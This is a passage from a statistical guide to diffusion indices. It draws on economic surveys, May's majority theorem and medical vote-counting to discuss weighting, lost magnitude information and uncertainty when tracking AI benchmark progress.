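The expert weights turn a decline into a small advance. Doubling the weight of one component that rose would have left B at −9, and doubling two would have brought it to 0. Doubling the third made it positive. An expert who already knew November's scores could have chosen the weights to produce an advance, so the weights have to be set before the scores are known.

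An author can quickly check how fragile a verdict is by calculating how much weight would have to move to change the sign of B. Moving one percentage point of weight from falling to rising components raises B by two points, so more than |B|/2 points have to move. That threshold is 10 points in November and 25 in July. Reporting it with B shows readers how much they would have to disagree with the weights to change the verdict. The OECD recommends the more thorough check of recalculating the index with several plausible sets of weights and with individual indicators left out, then reporting the range.

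Statistical weights avoid the argument about how important each indicator is, but they don't measure importance. The Chicago Fed (2012) built a weighted diffusion index from the 85 indicators in its National Activity Index, using their existing weights. It adds up the weights of the indicators making a positive contribution and subtracts the weights of the rest. In the 2008 recession, this index reached its lowest point in September, four months before the smoothed activity index did. The bank found that a plain count was worse at giving early warning, but it published no figures for the comparison.

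That is some evidence for weighting, but the Chicago Fed could test its weights against a long record of recessions, and AI has no such record. Weights based on data quality are easier to obtain, but the OECD points out that such weights favour whatever is already easy to measure. In AI, that would give still more weight to mathematics and programming.

Correlated indicators raise a similar problem, because including two tests of one skill counts that skill twice. The usual remedy is to reduce the weight of both. The OECD is wary of doing this automatically. Its example is the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. They may measure one thing or two separate steps in adopting a technology. The correlation alone doesn't show which, so someone has to look at what each indicator measures. Five benchmarks that all test how well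 a system repairs software faults should probably share the weight of one indicator, but a benchmark for writing software and another for breaking into it may each deserve full weight, even if their scores rise together.

### Averaging several diffusion indices

Giving each domain equal weight is the same as calculating a diffusion index for each domain and averaging them. The average is a composite diffusion index, and the best-known business surveys publish one as their headline figure.

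ISM (2026) defines the PMI as the plain average of five diffusion indices. In June 2026 these were 56.0 for new orders, 52.2 for production, 49.7 for employment, 57.4 for supplier deliveries and 51.4 for inventories, which average 53.3. Until 2008 ISM used weights of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, in the same order. With those weights the June figure would have been 53.5.

The weights hardly matter here because the five indices are close together, but they matter more when one component moves alone. In one January before the change, the inventories index fell from 48.5 to 39.9. Haver Analytics calculated that this took 0.84 points off the PMI, because inventories had a weight of 10 per cent. With equal weights, the PMI would have lost about 1.7 points.

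Polarity can matter more than either set of weights. Supplier deliveries had the highest of the five June figures, and ISM counts slower deliveries as better. If it counted them as worse, that component would be 42.6 and the PMI would be 50.4, barely above the balance point.

The Richmond Fed's composite uses net balances, so its balance point is 0. The Richmond Fed (2026) gives shipments a weight of 33 per cent, new orders 40 and employment 27. For May 2026, NAM's *Fifth District Manufacturing Picks Up as Shipments and New Orders Turn Higher*, from an American manufacturers' association, gives the three indices as 16, 17 and 3. The composite is

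0.33 × 16 + 0.40 × 17 + 0.27 × 3 = 12.9

which the bank rounds to 13. Equal weights would give 12. Pinto and Waddell report that the best weights for following the national economy differ from the best ones for the bank's own region. So even with identical survey answers, no single set of weights is right for every purpose.

An average also lets a strong component make up for a weak one. In June 2026 the PMI showed expansion although its employment index was below 50. Such offsetting may be acceptable for manufacturing but is harder to accept if the components are, for example, the reliability of AI systems and their security against theft.

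The OECD suggests a geometric average, which multiplies n components and takes the nth root, when a weak component should pull the total down further. In October 1997, D was 50 for factories, 67 for households and 67 for finance. The ordinary average is 61.1 and the geometric one 60.6, so the choice makes almost no difference. In November, D was 75, 0 and 33 for the same domains. The ordinary average is 36, but the geometric one is 0 because all three household indicators fell. A domain with only three indicators will reach 0 fairly often, so the geometric average is too harsh for a small index. Printing D for each domain next to the total is simpler and gives readers more information.

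### May's theorem

The best argument for counting every indicator equally comes from voting theory. Each indicator's score of +1, 0 or −1 can be treated as a vote, and the index combines the votes into a result of +1 (advancing), 0 (balanced) or −1 (declining). May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions most people would accept for an election. Here, simple majority means taking the sign of B.

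Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, states the conditions formally and, for each one, gives a rule that breaks only that condition. Below, f is the rule that combines the directional scores s₁ to sₙ.

| Condition | Exact statement | A rule that breaks only this one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisiveness | f gives exactly one verdict for every possible list of scores | In a tie, declare both +1 and −1 |
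| Equal treatment of voters | Exchanging scores among the indicators never changes f | Count the first indicator twice |
| Equal treatment of directions | f(−s₁, …, −sₙ) = −f(s₁, …, sₙ) | Require twice as many rises as falls |
| Positive responsiveness | If the verdict is 0 or +1 and one score goes up while the others stay the same, the verdict becomes or remains +1 | Give a verdict other than 0 only if all scores are +1 or all are −1 |

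The proof starts from the fact that a rule treating all indicators alike can depend only on the numbers of +1s, 0s and −1s. Suppose that three of seven scores are +1, one is 0 and three are −1, as in the University of Georgia's *May's Theorem*, and that the verdict is +1. Reversing every score must change the verdict to −1, but the reversed list has the same counts, so its verdict must also be +1. A verdict of −1 leads to the same contradiction, so a tie must give 0. Any list with more rises than falls can be built from a tie by raising scores one at a time, and by the last condition each step gives +1. Reversing the signs then shows that more falls than rises must give −1.

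The decisiveness condition is easy to meet once every indicator has a score, but the theorem does not cover missing scores.

Equal treatment of voters is much harder to justify for benchmarks. In an election it protects people, who all have the same claim to be heard, but nobody is wronged if a benchmark gets half a vote. The index's author also decides how many benchmarks to include, and can add three more programming tests, which would give programming more weight, without breaking any of May's conditions.

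Giving improvements and setbacks equal weight is reasonable if a setback is as bad as an improvement is good. Suppose an index of AI safety covers a year in which more companies publish their test results and AI systems cause more deaths. The two scores cancel, but few people would say the extra publishing made up for the extra deaths.

Positive responsiveness can be too strict for noisy data. Suppose an author reports any D between 45 and 55 as "balanced". If ten of twenty indicators are improving and ten are worsening, and one of the worsening indicators changes to unchanged, D rises from 50 to 52.5 but the verdict stays the same. This violates positive responsiveness, but it is sensible when a single score could easily be wrong.

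The theorem covers only the sign of B, so it is no reason to think a D of 75 is better than one of 60. It also covers only two alternatives, such as this year and last year. Hansen points out that majority choices among three alternatives can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Comparisons among three years of an index can be circular in the same way.

| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
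| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Second | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Third | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Two of the three indicators rise from year 1 to year 2, and two rise from year 2 to year 3, so B is +33 both times and its running total reaches +67. But two of the three are lower in year 3 than in year 1, so comparing those two years directly gives −33. An author who publishes a running total should also compare the latest values directly with the starting values.

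### When some changes matter more

If a worsening is worse than an improvement is good, the author can count it more heavily. With a penalty λ (lambda) for each fall, the balance becomes

I − λW

where I and W are again the percentages improving and worsening. To choose λ, ask how many improvements it would take to make up for one worsening. If the answer is two, λ is 2 and the balance is positive only when rises outnumber falls by more than two to one. In September 1997, with six rises and three falls, it is exactly 0. In October, with six and four, it is −20, whereas B is +20.

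The penalty can make the index negative through noise alone. If half the indicators rise and half fall by chance, B is 0, but with λ = 2 the balance is −50. The thresholds for counting a change therefore need to be wide enough to remove most of the noise. The Chicago Fed's index has a milder asymmetry because it counts a neutral indicator as negative. Counting neutral indicators this way would have reduced B from 50 to 40 in July 1997.

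Even if worsening carries a large penalty, enough improvements can outweigh it. The OECD advises against averaging when this is unacceptable, for example when economic growth should not make up for environmental damage. A simple alternative is a blocking rule. The author names an indicator in advance, and if it worsens, the verdict can't be better than 0. In the table below, the blocking indicator is the interest rate spread.

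| 1997 | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises / falls | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 6 / 3 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| Sign of B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Falls count double | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Spread can block | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The spread blocks three of the four positive verdicts, although the next American recession did not begin until 2001. A blocking rule meets only the first of May's four conditions. It gives one indicator special power, that indicator can prevent positive verdicts but not negative ones, and improvements in the other indicators have no effect while the block lasts.

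The blocking rule also makes the verdict depend on the errors of very few measurements. If five indicators can each block an advance, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of a false fall in a given year, there will be at least one false fall in 41 per cent of years (1 − 0.9⁵). The rule is therefore best kept for one or two well-measured indicators whose worsening nobody would accept in exchange for gains elsewhere. The author should still publish B alongside the verdict, so that readers can tell a blocked advance from a year in which rises and falls were equal.

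## What is lost when magnitude is dropped

D doesn't measure how far the indicators move, so it can be the same in an excellent year and a bad one. If the sizes of the changes are known, simple arithmetic separates the information in D from the information lost.

### The two missing averages

Take n indicators in the same unit, such as tests scored from 0 to 100. Over a year, n₊ of them rise, by R points on average, and n₋ fall, by F points on average (F is a positive number). The rises add up to n₊ × R and the falls to n₋ × F. Subtracting the falls from the rises and dividing by n gives

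average change = (n₊/n) × R − (n₋/n) × F

Indicators that stay the same add nothing, though if there is a threshold, movements below it leave a small remainder. D depends only on the two shares, n₊/n and n₋/n, so R and F do not affect it. In all three cases below, eight of ten indicators rise and two fall.

| Average rise (R) | Average fall (F) | Average change | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = +1.4 | 80 |
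| 20 | 1 | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 1 = +15.8 | 80 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 30 = −5.2 | 80 |

The average change is negative whenever F/R, the ratio of the average fall to the average rise, is larger than n₊/n₋, the ratio of the number of rises to the number of falls. With eight rises and two falls, the average fall has to be more than four times as large as the average rise. With six rises and four falls, where D is 60, it only has to be more than one and a half times as large. A D close to 50 is therefore weak evidence about the direction of the average change, even if every indicator is measured perfectly.

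The average doesn't determine D either. If one indicator rises by 14 points and the other nine stay the same, the average change is again +1.4, but D is 55.

### When the net balance is proportional to growth

If rises and falls have the same average size m, the identity simplifies to

average change = m × B/100

In a footnote to *The Diffusion of Business Cycles*, Moore states the condition under which B is proportional to the growth of a total, such as national employment. The changes in the components must all have the same absolute size, and that size must stay constant over time. A running total of B then follows the path of the actual total exactly.

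The running total of B can misstate the change in the average indicator if the size of the monthly moves changes. Suppose B is +20 for five months while every indicator moves up or down by 1 point a month, then −20 for five months while every indicator moves by 3 points a month. The running total of B returns to zero, but the average indicator gains 1 point and then loses 3, ending 2 points lower.

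Moore extends this to industries of unequal size. If all industries grow or shrink by the same percentage, B is still proportional to total growth as long as each industry is weighted by its size. Suppose an industry with 900,000 workers shrinks by 2 per cent and one with 100,000 grows by 2 per cent. Counting the two equally gives a B of 0. Weighting them by employment gives a B of −80, and multiplying 2 per cent by −80/100 gives −1.6 per cent, the true change in total employment.

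Real industries don't meet either version of the condition because they differ in size and in how far they move, and both differences change over time. Moore therefore concluded that "no such simple relationship holds in practice". He still expected the two measures to be correlated, and found some evidence that they often are.

The leading index for November 1997 shows how far real data can be from the condition. In the Conference Board's published figures, orders for capital goods rose from 47,387 to 55,182, or 16 per cent, and the money supply rose from 3,563.5 to 3,583.0, or 0.5 per cent. Both scored +1, although the rise in the money supply was ordinary and the rise in orders was more than five times the largest of the previous four months. B was −20 that month because six of the ten components fell. But the plain average of the ten changes (with claims reversed, and using percentage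 points for components that are already percentages) was about +1 per cent. Capital goods orders alone account for this disagreement, since the average without them is −0.7 per cent.

### Jobs and wages

The missing averages matter more in practice when they vary. If R and F are much the same from month to month, changes in growth come mostly from changes in the shares, and D tracks growth well. Pinto, Sarte and Sharp (2015), in *Learning About Consumer Uncertainty from Qualitative Surveys*, checked this for American employment, using monthly growth rates in roughly 264 sectors.

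One method splits each month's growth into a part due to breadth, a part due to depth and an interaction between the two. In an invented example, 60 per cent of sectors grow by 4 per cent in a normal month and 40 per cent shrink by 3 per cent. In a bad month, only 30 per cent grow, still by 4 per cent, and 70 per cent shrink by 6 per cent.

| | Calculation | Growth | Difference from normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
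| Normal month | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 | +1.2 | |
| Only the shares change (breadth) | 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Only the sizes change (depth) | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Both change (the bad month) | 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 | −3.0 | −4.2 |

Breadth and depth account for 3.3 of the 4.2 points lost. The remaining 0.9 points come from their interaction, because the additional shrinking sectors also shrink faster than usual.

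For the real data from 1990 to 2014, Pinto and colleagues report how much each part varied from month to month.

| Employment growth, annualised | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Total | 2.8 |
| Breadth | 1.8 |
| Depth | 0.9 |
| Interaction and remainder | 0.7 |

Breadth varied twice as much as depth, and the paper concludes that most movements in employment reflect how many sectors are growing. The average rise (3.84 per cent) was also close to the average fall (3.22 per cent), so this part of Moore's condition roughly held.

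The conclusion is reasonable, but the table supports it less strongly than it seems to. When the standard deviations are squared to give variances, breadth's variance is only about 41 per cent of the total, depth's is 10 per cent and the interaction's is 6 per cent. The remaining 42 per cent or so comes from the parts moving together, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. This overlap helps someone using D as a quick guide to employment, because when breadth falls, depth is usually getting worse too.

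The pattern weakened in the recession of 2007 to 2009, when depth contributed as much to the fall in employment as breadth did. Pinto found that it broke down in the pandemic recession of 2020, when depth dominated both the collapse and the recovery. This is probably partly because B is close to −100 once nearly every sector is losing jobs, so it can't fall much further, however many jobs each sector loses. The same limit applies at the top of the scale, which matters for AI benchmarks because most of them rise every year, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

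The Richmond Fed repeated the exercise for its own region, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina. *Predicting Economic Activity through Richmond Fed Surveys* (Waddell, 2015) reports that breadth drove employment in the region except during the 2007 to 2009 recession, when depth mattered equally. The bank also checked whether its survey of about 200 firms measures breadth correctly. It compared the survey index with a "synthetic" diffusion index built from official records that cover 97 per cent of civilian jobs. The correlation was 0.68 over the whole period and 0.77 from June 2002 to December 2014. This result is useful because the survey appears within a week or so, whereas the official records take six months.

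An index can measure breadth accurately and still be a poor guide to the total. Breadth explains most of the variation in employment growth in Virginia and the Carolinas, but Waddell reports that it seems less relevant in Maryland, West Virginia and the District of Columbia. Even a perfect survey of breadth would therefore track total employment less well in those three places than in Virginia and the Carolinas.

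Pinto, Waddell and Sarte (2015), in *Monitoring Economic Activity in Real Time Using Diffusion Indices*, found that when average wages in the region grew faster than usual, the diffusion index often pointed to slower growth, and vice versa. This happens because firms differ less in whether they raise pay than in how much they raise it. A firm that raises pay by 3 per cent one year and 6 per cent the next scores +1 both times. Better data would not help, because the index records only the direction of each change. Pinto and Waddell conclude that no diffusion index predicts wage changes well, whether it is built from a survey or from official records.

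### Counting studies in medicine

Medical researchers have argued about the same loss of information for decades. To combine several studies of one treatment, they usually prefer a meta-analysis, which averages the measured effects and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In the crude alternative, vote counting, the reviewer sorts the studies by whether they found a statistically significant benefit, significant harm or neither, and adopts the finding of the largest group.

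Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed in 1985 that if studies have low statistical power, vote counting fails to find a real effect as the number of studies grows (cited in Viechtbauer 2016). Power is the probability that a study of a real effect gives a significant result. Suppose the treatment works and each study has a power of 30 per cent. Significant results in the wrong direction are rare enough to ignore, so the vote count favours the treatment only if more than half the studies give significant results.

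| Number of studies | Chance that the count finds the effect |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 16% |
| 25 | 2% |
| 101 | less than 0.01% |

Luck sometimes produces a majority of significant results among five studies, but among a hundred the share is close to 30 per cent, so the reviewer is almost certain to reach the wrong answer.

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, now tells its reviewers not to combine studies by counting significant results. Its guidance, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), calls this method "unacceptable". It also warns against improvised rules, such as one review's decision to count any effect above 10 per cent as a benefit when the study had not reported significance. But reviewers may count directions when the studies report nothing else or use incompatible measures. Each effect then counts as beneficial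 or harmful according to its sign, regardless of its size or significance.

Counting studies by the sign of their estimates, rather than by whether they are statistically significant, makes a large difference. A study with 30 per cent power has a true effect about 1.44 times its standard error, so its estimate has the correct sign 92 per cent of the time. Even with five such studies, most will have the correct sign more than 99 per cent of the time.

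In *The effect direction plot revisited*, Hilton Boon and Thomson (2020) applied the new guidance to a review of how warmer, more energy-efficient housing affects health. They stopped using statistical significance to decide each study's overall direction, as an earlier version of the method had done. The studies measured respiratory health in several ways, including wheezing and how often people coughed. Of ten studies, five pointed to better respiratory health, one to worse, and four were unclear. The five-to-one majority is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22 per cent of the time.

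Counting directions still treats large and small studies alike. In an example from *Why vote-counting is bad*, two small studies with 50 participants in total find a large effect and one with 550 finds almost none, so the vote is two to one in favor of the small studies' result. McKenzie and Brennan therefore rank direction counts below meta-analysis and methods that combine p-values, which make better use of the data.

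Cochrane's rule appears to conflict with the advice to set each indicator's threshold according to its measurement error, since a rise that passes such a threshold is statistically significant. Suppose every indicator in an index truly improves by 1.44 times the standard error of its measured change.

| Threshold | Improving | Unchanged | Worsening | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.96 standard errors | 30% | 70% | 0% | 65 |
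| None | 92% | 0% | 8% | 92 |

With the threshold, D greatly understates how widespread the improvement is. But D is still above 50, and adding more indicators makes it more likely to stay there, because D counts an unchanged indicator as half an improvement instead of a vote against. The medical paradox returns only if the author asks whether *most* indicators improved, since 30 per cent is not a majority however many indicators are added. An author who uses thresholds should therefore judge the overall direction by B, not by the share improving. Also publishing D without thresholds would show whether the "unchanged" scores hide many small gains.

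### Why drop magnitude at all?

Although the sizes of changes carry a lot of information, one good reason to drop them is that they are often unreliable. Orders for capital goods rose by 16 per cent in November 1997, then fell by 20 per cent in December. The average of the ten changes went from about +1 to about −2 per cent, almost entirely because of this one component. Its change of direction could move D by only 10 points, however far it fell. The same limit applies to mistakes, such as the apparent coding error in that December's share prices.

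Another reason to drop magnitude, besides mixed units, is that an average depends on the scale even when all the indicators are percentages. If one benchmark score rises from 2 to 4 per cent while another falls from 95 to 90, the average change is negative in percentage points but positive in relative terms.

| Scale | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Average | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
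| Points | +2 | −5 | −1.5 | Worse |
| Percentage change in the score | +100% | −5% | +47% | Better |
| Percentage change in the error rate | −2% | +100% | +49% | Worse |

All three scales are defensible, and the verdict depends on which one the author chooses. D is 50 on every one of them. More generally, any transformation that preserves the order of the values, such as taking logarithms, leaves every direction the same. (A threshold has to be converted along with the data.)

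Moore gives a more technical reason. Growth rates of economic totals are often so irregular that economists first smooth the total by replacing each month's value with an average of that month and the months around it. This rounds off the peaks. If production rises by 2 units a month to a peak and then falls by 2 a month, a three-month average at the peak is about 1.3 units below the actual value.

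| Monthly change | Two months before the peak | One month before | Month of the peak | Month after | Two months after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original series | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Smoothed series | +2 | +2 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −2 |
| Direction of both | + | + | + | − | − |

In the smoothed series, growth seems to slow before the peak, although it was constant until the end. Smoothing does not change the directions, so Moore concluded that a diffusion index is free of this bias even when it uses smoothed components. This matters for his claim that expansions narrow before they end, because smoothing could otherwise have created the narrowing.

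His conclusion is exactly right only if the turn is symmetrical. If production rises by 1 unit a month and then falls by 4, the three-month average starts to fall in the month of the peak, so the directional score turns negative one month too early. An author who smooths the components should check for this, particularly with series that rise slowly and collapse quickly.

Counting how many components rose can also show changes that the aggregate figure obscures. One of Moore's examples is average hourly pay in manufacturing, which can fall in a recession because factories that make durable goods, such as cars and machinery, pay more than other factories and cut more hours. Suppose they pay $30 an hour, the other factories pay $20, and each group accounts for half of all hours, so the average is $25. If pay then rises to $31 and $20.50, but the durable goods factories' share of hours drops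 to 30 per cent, the average falls to $23.65. A diffusion index of pay would be 100, because pay rose in both groups.

### Broida's objection

In June 1955, the economist Arthur Broida questioned whether diffusion indices added anything to ordinary growth rates. He had studied the components of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production and found that their diffusion index was closely correlated with the growth of the total. He saw little reason to prefer the diffusion index, because the growth rate was already available and included information about size that the diffusion index left out. He also doubted that the diffusion indices available at the time were any better for forecasting.

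Moore replied four months later in the same journal. He accepted the correlation and pointed out that economists in Munich were already using it to estimate totals from survey answers. But he denied that it made the diffusion index redundant, because the extra information in a growth rate can obscure the picture, as it does after smoothing, or be more useful when kept separate. A diffusion index also contains information that the growth rate does not.

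His best evidence came from durable goods. A larger share of durable goods industries than of other industries grew in expansions and shrank in contractions, which shows that durable goods industries move together. Their total output also swings more widely, but that alone would not have shown they move together, because the individual industries also have larger swings, which could produce the same total without any coordination.

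Moore also argued that breadth could matter for economic theory. A firm deciding whether to invest presumably responds to changes in its own output rather than the nation's, and it may respond differently to a fall than to a rise. Two years with the same national growth could then lead to different amounts of investment, depending on how many firms were growing.

Both men had a point. Broida was right that D adds nothing to the complete data, since anyone who has every component's change can calculate D from those changes. But he was comparing D with the growth of the total, which is only one number. As the cases at the start of this section show, the same D can occur with very different averages, and the reverse is also true, so it is better to publish both. Many sets of AI indicators have no total to publish, so Broida's objection has less force there than it had for industrial production.

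### Testing whether breadth or depth matters more

Pinto and Waddell recommend using a diffusion index as a measure of change only where breadth explains more of the variation than depth. An author can test this on past data for any group of indicators that share a unit. The calculation is the same as for employment:

1. For each period, record the shares rising and falling, the average rise R and the average fall F, and calculate the average change.
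2. Average the shares, R and F over all periods.
3. Calculate a breadth series, using each period's own shares with the long-run R and F.
4. Calculate a depth series, using the long-run shares with each period's own R and F.
5. Divide the covariance of each series with the average change by the variance of the average change.

The last step calculates how much breadth, depth and their interaction each contribute to the variation. A fixed rule divides their overlap among them, so the contributions add up to 100 per cent. The rule is a convention, but it makes different groups of indicators comparable.

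In an invented example with ten benchmarks over four years, the long-run shares are 80 per cent rising and 20 per cent falling, and the long-run R and F are 5.75 and 1.25.

| Year | Rising / falling | R | F | Average change | Breadth series | Depth series | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 / 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.35 | 1.4 | 80 |
| 2 | 9 / 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 5.05 | 2.2 | 90 |
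| 3 | 8 / 2 | 8 | 1 | 6.2 | 4.35 | 6.2 | 80 |
| 4 | 7 / 3 | 10 | 2 | 6.4 | 3.65 | 7.6 | 70 |

The contributions are −14 per cent for breadth, 117 per cent for depth and −3 per cent for the interaction. Breadth's contribution is negative because fewer benchmarks improved even as the average gain rose. Between the second and fourth years, D fell from 90 to 70 while the average gain more than doubled. These benchmarks behave like wages, and an author who used D to judge the pace of progress would conclude that it had slowed when it had sped up. D would still correctly show that fewer benchmarks were improving.

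Four years are far too few for a real test, since one unusual year could decide the result. Even a long record can mislead if it covers only calm periods. Employment passed this kind of test for decades before 2020, but in the pandemic the depth of job losses mattered more than how widely they spread. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation without the most extreme periods and looking at those periods separately.

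Without a usable record of sizes, the author can still check how often the directional scores change. If indicators often switch between rising, falling and staying the same, breadth could be driving the average. If nearly all of them rise every year, D hardly moves, so any change in the pace of progress must come from depth.

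## How certain the index is

In the last example, D fell from 90 to 70 because two more of the ten benchmarks worsened instead of improving. A difference of two indicators could easily be luck. For a random sample of firms, a simple formula gives how large an error luck can cause. An author who has chosen the indicators needs other checks, and must also allow for indicators that move together.

### The margin of error in a survey

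Let i and w be the shares improving and worsening as proportions (I/100 and W/100), and let b be B/100. If someone picks a firm at random, its directional score is +1 with probability i, −1 with probability w and otherwise 0. The average score is i − w, which is b. The squared score is 1 for any firm that reported a change and 0 for the rest, so its average is i + w. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average, or i + w − b². Averaging n independent answers divides this by n:

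variance of b = (i + w − b²)/n

For the 132 firms in the Richmond Fed example, i + w is 0.667 and b is 0.288. The standard error is √((0.667 − 0.083)/132) = 0.067, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.13. B is therefore 29 ± 13, and D, which moves half as much, is 64 ± 6.5. Employment almost certainly rose at more firms than it fell at. But if B were 15 in an independent sample the next month, the drop could be due to chance, because the margin for a difference between two such samples is about 18 points.

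Pinto gives a much narrower band for the same survey. He writes that readings between −4 and 4 do not differ statistically from zero, but he does not state the confidence level. A table in the Richmond Fed's *Appendix* (2022) explains most of the gap. It multiplies the standard error by 1 instead of 1.96, which gives only 68 per cent confidence. Also, about 70 per cent of firms report no change in a typical month, compared with 33 per cent in the example. With 80 firms, the band is then √(0.3/80), or ±6. *What do Diffusion Indices Tell Us?* (Pinto, 2019) gives ±5 at the same confidence level. A band of ±4 would need about 190 firms if 70 per cent reported no change, but the survey had between 60 and 140, so a small part of the gap remains unexplained.

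The choice of confidence level matters more than these small differences. If rises and falls were truly equal, the index would still fall outside a 68 per cent band by chance in nearly one month out of three. For a typical month with 85 firms, the 95 per cent band is ±12.

The formula fails when every answer is the same. If all 12 firms in a sample improve, b is 1 and the variance is 0, which implies no uncertainty. Yet even if 22 per cent of all firms were not improving, a sample of 12 would include none of them 5 per cent of the time. This matters for AI benchmarks, which often all rise together.

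The standard error of a composite index also depends on the covariances between its parts. Suppose 40 per cent of 100 firms report higher orders, 20 per cent report lower orders, and the shares for shipments are the same. Each index has a standard error of 7.5 points. If the two sets of answers are unrelated, their average has a standard error of 5.3 points. If every firm gives the same answer to both questions, adding the second question leaves the standard error at 7.5 points. Pinto found that the correlation between shipments and new orders explained a large part of the uncertainty in the Richmond Fed's composite.

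Pinto and colleagues calculated such margins for the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, which combines five questions put to about 500 people. The 95 per cent margin averaged ±3.5 points between 1978 and 2014. In October 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that consumers had become less optimistic, based on a fall in the index from 77.5 to 75.2, which was smaller than the average margin.

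### Disagreement

B is 0 both when the indicators split evenly between improving and worsening and when none of them move. The variance of a single score, V = i + w − b², distinguishes these two cases.

| Improving / unchanged / worsening (%) | B | V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 60 / 0 / 40 | 20 | 0.96 |
| 20 / 80 / 0 | 20 | 0.16 |

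V measures more than conflict. If half the indicators improve and the other half stay the same, V is 0.25 even though nothing gets worse. Readers need B to interpret V, and the two together determine the shares I, U and W. Printing the three shares gives readers the same information in a form they can understand immediately.

Pinto, Sarte and Sharp (2020), in *The Information Content and Statistical Properties of Diffusion Indexes*, used the variance to measure polarisation among households in the Michigan survey. Polarisation fell during the 1990s and then rose from about 2000. In 2014, during the weakest American recovery since the Second World War, it was at its highest level in data going back to 1978. According to their working paper, the standard deviation of the sentiment index was by then about 25 per cent higher than in the 1980s and 1990s. Households had become both more confident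 on average and more divided. Part of the increase in polarisation came from people who gave the same answer, good or bad, about the country's next year and next five years.

The employment data moved the other way in the recession of 2007 to 2009, when polarisation among industries fell to its lowest level since the series began in 1990 because nearly all of them were losing jobs.

The three economists' proposal that polarisation measures uncertainty is less clearly right, because two households can give opposite answers and both be sure of them. For current conditions, Pinto found that polarisation in the Michigan survey behaved much like a standard measure of macroeconomic uncertainty, but it did not follow the VIX, which measures expected swings in the stock market. Readers also cannot infer disagreement from the index itself. In the Richmond Fed's surveys, Pinto and Waddell found almost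 no correlation between an index and its standard deviation.

### Checks for chosen indicators

The variance formula assumes random sampling, so it does not fit indicators that an author has picked. Pinto and colleagues put a sampling interval around the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment index, although its 264 sectors are the whole set, not a sample. Such an interval makes sense only if the month's results are one draw from many possible results.

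For an AI index, it is more useful to ask how much D depends on which indicators the index includes. Suppose an author has twelve indicators across four domains.

| Domain | Directional scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | +1, +1, +1 | 1 |
| Mathematics | +1, +1, +1 | 1 |
| Science | +1, +1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Robotics | 0, −1, −1 | −0.67 |

Eight improved, two were unchanged and two worsened, so B is 50 and D is 75.

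A sign test leaves out the unchanged indicators and gives the probability that ten tosses of a fair coin would produce at least eight heads. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 45 have eight heads, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so the one-sided p-value is 56/1,024, or 0.055. If the author had no reason in advance to expect improvement, splits at least this uneven in the other direction should also count, which doubles the p-value to 0.11.

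A fair coin is the wrong comparison for benchmarks that nearly always rise. If nine out of ten normally improve in a year, at least eight out of ten will improve in 93 per cent of years. The year in the example would then be ordinary, or slightly worse than usual. A better test compares the year with the usual share of improvements, if the record is long enough to estimate that share.

The OECD's check, which leaves out one indicator at a time, gives a D of 73 without an improving indicator and 82 without a worsening one, so no single indicator determines the result. Leaving out a whole domain changes D more, to 67 without programming and 94 without robotics.

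Resampling by domain extends this check. The author draws four domains at random from the list, allowing repeats, so that one draw might contain programming twice and no robotics, and then recalculates D. The author can repeat this a few thousand times or, with only four domains, work through all 256 possible draws. The middle 95 per cent of those 256 draws give values of D from 38 to 100. The variance formula, which treats the twelve indicators as independent, gives a range of 53 to 97. That range excludes 50, the value at which rises and falls balance, but the resampling range includes it. Four domains are too few for a precise range, but the comparison shows how much narrower the range becomes when similar indicators are treated as independent.

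### The effective number of indicators

Suppose each of n scores has variance v and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum is nv from the individual scores plus n(n − 1)rv from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With m independent indicators it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of indicators:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

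| Indicators (n) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

Twenty indicators with a correlation r of 0.5 between them carry about as much information as two independent ones. Eighty more would add almost nothing, because the effective number m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. In the example with twelve indicators, an r of 0.3 would reduce the effective number to 2.8 and raise the standard error of B from 22 to 46 points. It would also make the sign test misleading, because the test treats every improvement as independent.

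This correction matters when an author treats each indicator as separate evidence of progress. A random sample of firms does not need it. If a recession makes most firms cut jobs in the same month, the survey still estimates the share cutting jobs as precisely as before.

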